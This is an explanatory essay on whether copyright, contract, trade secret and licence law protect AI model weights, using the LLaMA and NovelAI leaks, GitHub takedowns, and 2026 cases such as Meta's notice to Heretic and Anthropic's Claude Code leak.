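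GitHub normally expects a copyright owner to list every fork, as Anlatan did. But if a repository and its forks number more than 100, the owner can instead state that it has reviewed a representative number of forks and believes most or all of them infringe. Meta's notice included this statement, and GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories. These were copies of a project for downloading LLaMA, so their number is weak evidence of how many people had the model.

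Anlatan's notice included a statement under penalty of perjury that its information was accurate. In Meta's notice, OpSec stated under penalty of perjury only that it was authorised to act for the rights holder. It also stated that the information was accurate, but not under penalty of perjury.

The takedown made LLaMA harder to find on GitHub. It could not remove the torrent or the files on Cloudflare and Hugging Face, and huggyllama's copy of the smallest model was still popular in 2026. Presser wanted to send a counter-notice arguing that copyright doesn't cover weights, because an automatic process produces them. That would have required Meta to either sue or let GitHub restore the script.

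### Whether copyright protects weights

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley conclude that copyright probably does not protect most models' weights. Their first argument is that a copyrighted work needs a human author, but nobody chooses the individual numbers in a model. Developers select the data and the training method, and software computes the numbers.

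The US Copyright Office applied similar reasoning to AI-generated text and pictures in March 2023. It compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the user asks for something but the machine determines how it is made. Henderson and Lemley think a developer's control over the weights is at least as indirect as the user's control over the output.

Developers could reply that their choices about data and training require skill and judgement. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether such choices are enough to make someone the author. Similarly, a photographer can be the author of a picture without setting each pixel, because of choices about the subject, angle and light. But a photographer can see roughly what the picture will look like, while a developer can't predict any particular weight.

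cosmojg, a commenter on Hacker News, points to *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that copyright requires a human author. The commenter calls this a partial test of the argument about weights. It is not a very close one. Thaler had tried to register a picture that he said a machine had made by itself, whereas Meta would name its engineers as authors and describe their decisions.

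Weights might fall outside copyright even if they have a human author, because copyright doesn't protect methods or systems. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the Supreme Court held that the copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system did not stop other people from using the system. McCabe argues in *Shadow Derivatives* (2026) that weights are functional in the same way. They enable a model to make predictions, and nobody reads them as expression.

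Ordinary software provides the strongest counterargument. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The result is functional and almost unreadable, but copying it infringes copyright. Someone who downloads LLaMA also copies a complete file. Henderson and Lemley answer that compiled code is a translation of something a person wrote, while weights are not. Meta's engineers wrote the training software, but running it again from a different random starting point would produce different weights.

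A developer could instead claim copyright in its selection of training data. US law can protect a creative selection even when the person who made it owns none of the items. But most developers filter large parts of the web automatically, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that this is creative enough. They also doubt that the weights resemble the dataset closely enough to count as a version of it.

A developer would also take a risk by claiming that weights contain the training data. If weights are a compressed copy of the training set, as *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* considers, the people who wrote the books and articles in that set may have rights in the weights. Authors suing AI companies have made a similar argument, which the companies have disputed.

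Copyright protects the software that runs a model more clearly than it protects the weights. This doesn't help the developer much, because users can run the weights with somebody else's software. People who had leaked copies of LLaMA could use llama.cpp and avoid Meta's code.

The case against copyright in model weights seems stronger, at least in the United States, but it is still a prediction. Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had sued for damages or an order enforcing its terms of use. A judge might also sympathise with a developer if a rival had copied an expensive model in full and started selling it.

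### Contracts

A contract can restrict the use of weights even if copyright doesn't, but only for people who agreed to it. The researchers Meta approved had accepted its terms, so if one of them leaked LLaMA, that person broke a contract. The contract did not bind people who found the torrent on 4chan and had never agreed to it.

Under Meta's Llama 2 licence, anyone who uses or distributes any part of the model accepts the agreement, whether or not they click a button. Courts might not enforce this against everyone. Henderson and Lemley explain that US courts generally enforce terms when a user has clicked to accept them. But the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states does not enforce terms that a website merely posts somewhere. People often re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, so someone who downloads one of these copies may never see Meta's terms.

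Federal copyright law sometimes overrides state contract law, so a contract can be unenforceable even against someone who accepted it. The concern is that companies could use standard terms to create a private version of copyright. Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a term banning commercial use of a database because it considered the ban different from copyright.

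In 2024 Judge William Alsup took a stricter view when the social media company X Corp. tried to stop Bright Data from collecting and selling public posts. He ruled that X Corp. was using contract and other state-law claims to control material that copyright law left open. A non-commercial licence for weights is similar to ProCD's term, so it would have a good chance of being enforced in courts that follow the ProCD decision and a worse one before a judge who agreed with Alsup.

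McCabe wants courts to examine contracts more closely when they give a company exclusive control over something that copyright deliberately leaves free. He is mainly concerned with AI companies' standard customer agreements. His argument is less convincing when a company has shared an unreleased model with a few partners who promised to keep it private, because that promise restricts only those partners.

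Even a successful lawsuit may achieve little. The person who leaked a model may be a student or junior employee who can't pay much, and a judgment against them doesn't remove anyone else's copy.

Laws against hacking are similarly limited. They apply most clearly to the intruder who broke into NovelAI's systems, and probably don't apply to a researcher who passes on files that Meta sent. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people with permission to access information don't violate the main federal hacking law just by using it in a forbidden way. Presser's use of another person's private link falls somewhere between what the intruder did and what the researcher did.

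The DMCA also bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, but downloading weights from an ungated mirror doesn't break a lock. The ban also doesn't apply if copyright doesn't protect the weights.

### Trade secrets

Trade secret law doesn't require a human author. In the United States, it protects information that is valuable because other people don't have it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights that never leave a company's own servers fit this description well. Miqu might have qualified if Mistral's early customers had promised confidentiality. LLaMA is a harder case because Meta was offering it to researchers at many institutions, though a court might have accepted Meta's application process and licence as reasonable steps.

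Trade secret protection weakens as copies spread. Someone who knowingly takes stolen weights can be liable while the weights are still secret. Once thousands of strangers have downloaded them from a public website, a court may decide that they are no longer secret. The original thief would remain liable, but later downloaders probably would not. A developer that wants to rely on trade secret law therefore has to act quickly, perhaps within days.

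A developer that officially releases the same weights to displace a leaked model gives up any trade secret claim over future copying, because the weights are no longer secret. NovelAI lost little by publishing its V1 model in 2024, because copies had been public for almost two years. Releasing a successor does not have this effect. Llama 2 did not reveal the weights of the first LLaMA, so Meta kept whatever trade secret claim it still had to them.

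### Which copies a licence permits

When a developer has rights in its weights, the licence determines which copies are unauthorised. The table below compares the restrictive terms of the first LLaMA with three licences that allow people to share a model.

| Licence | Can users pass on copies? | What must accompany a copy? | Can the developer end the licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-only (first LLaMA) | No | Nothing, because users can't share copies | Depends on the agreement |
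| Llama 2 Community License | Yes | The agreement and an attribution notice | Yes, if the user breaks a term |
| MIT | Yes | The copyright notice and licence text | The licence doesn't address this |
| Apache 2.0 | Yes | The licence text, existing notices and a record of changes to files | No, for users who follow the terms |

The Llama 2 licence also ends if a user sues Meta, claiming that the model infringes the user's rights. If Meta terminates the agreement, the user has to delete the model. The licence has no term that lets Meta end it just because the company regrets the release, so if Meta withdrew Llama 2, people who had followed the terms could probably keep hosting their mirrors.

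Under these licences, an otherwise permitted mirror can be unauthorised because it omits the licence or notice. The host can usually fix this in minutes by adding the missing text, so a takedown request might not get the weights removed.

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM 2 and VibeVoice, whose licences differ in their wording on revocation. WizardLM 2 had the Apache 2.0 licence, which describes its copyright permission as perpetual and irrevocable. VibeVoice had the MIT licence, which doesn't use either word. Microsoft could argue that it can therefore revoke the permission for VibeVoice, but people who downloaded the model under those terms would have a strong counterargument, because Microsoft offered the licence to everyone with no expiry date and they relied on it.

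A licence has no effect if the person granting it has no right to do so. Someone who uploads stolen weights under the MIT licence gives downloaders no permission, even if the page looks official. When Stability AI challenged Runway's release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the important question was who could authorise the release, not what the licence allowed.

If copyright doesn't protect weights, most of these conditions also become hard to enforce. Henderson and Lemley explain that an open-source licence normally gives people permission to use a copyrighted work, and that they lose this permission if they break the conditions. Losing it matters little to people who don't need it. Contract law might still bind those who accepted the terms, but NovelAI, for example, would struggle to enforce its non-commercial condition against someone who got the model from a mirror without seeing the licence.

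The label "open source" can also mislead people about what a licence allows. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of the term, objects to Meta calling Llama open source. The definition rules out the kinds of restrictions in Meta's licence, such as special terms for very large companies.

Google avoided many of these problems in April 2026 by releasing Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 instead of its own Gemma terms. Meta did the same with Muse Glimmer that August. People have almost no reason to look for an unauthorised copy of a model under that licence. The licence prevents bootlegs more than it displaces them, because a mirror that includes the required notices is authorised from the start. The new releases don't change the terms of older models, so some copies of earlier Gemma and Llama models may still be unauthorised.

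### Enforcement in 2026

In 2026 a company acting for Meta emailed a legal notice to Heretic, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's project for removing models' safeguards. Heretic posted a statement on Reddit, which Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* summarises. Heretic said it was "recanting" and had removed all its Llama-derived models from the accounts it controlled. It also hoped, presumably sarcastically, for AI "controlled by those who have always known what is best for humanity".

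AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* also reports the removals. It is not clear whether Meta relied on copyright, contract or something else. Llama licences generally allow people to share altered versions, so Meta may have argued that Heretic broke a particular term. The Llama 2 licence, for instance, requires users to follow Meta's acceptable-use policy. Because Heretic complied, no court had to decide whether Meta's claim was valid.

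Heretic removed only the models in its own accounts. It then set up a mirror of its software on Codeberg, a code-hosting site with servers in Germany, planned more mirrors, and began working on ways to keep its models available without depending on a single host. Many other accounts publish altered models, so Meta's notice probably made little difference to the overall supply. It may also have led Heretic to make future removals harder.

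Anthropic's takedowns that year involved many more copies, but of code rather than weights. After accidentally exposing Claude Code's source code, the company had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed from GitHub, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. GitHub can disable a large group of forks after the copyright owner has reviewed only a sample, so that total may include many repositories that nobody checked individually.

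Anthropic had a stronger copyright claim over its source code than Meta had over LLaMA, because copyright clearly covers code that people write. The claim would be less certain for any parts that an AI model wrote. The Copyright Office's guidance requires applicants to exclude AI-generated portions when they register a work.

Source code is also much easier to copy than model weights. At an average of 40 bytes per line, the 500,000 exposed lines of Claude Code would take up about 20 MB, less than a ten-thousandth of the size of the LLaMA models. One programmer used AI tools to rewrite Claude Code in other programming languages, and that version remained online. A close translation can still infringe copyright, but a new program that does the same job without copying the original's expression generally does not. The nearest equivalent for a leaked model is to train another model on its answers,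 which costs more and usually produces an imperfect imitation.

### Whether developers have to report a leak

GitHub publishes the takedown notices it receives, so the details of Meta's and Anlatan's claims are public. Developers have only limited duties to tell governments that weights have leaked. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury.

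The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to report serious security breaches, including theft of weights, within five days of learning of them. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents.

These rules would probably not have applied to the LLaMA leak even if they had existed in 2023. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25. A common estimate of training calculations is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For the largest LLaMA model, this is 6 × 65.2 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.5 × 10^23, which is about 1/180 of California's threshold and 1/18 of the EU's.
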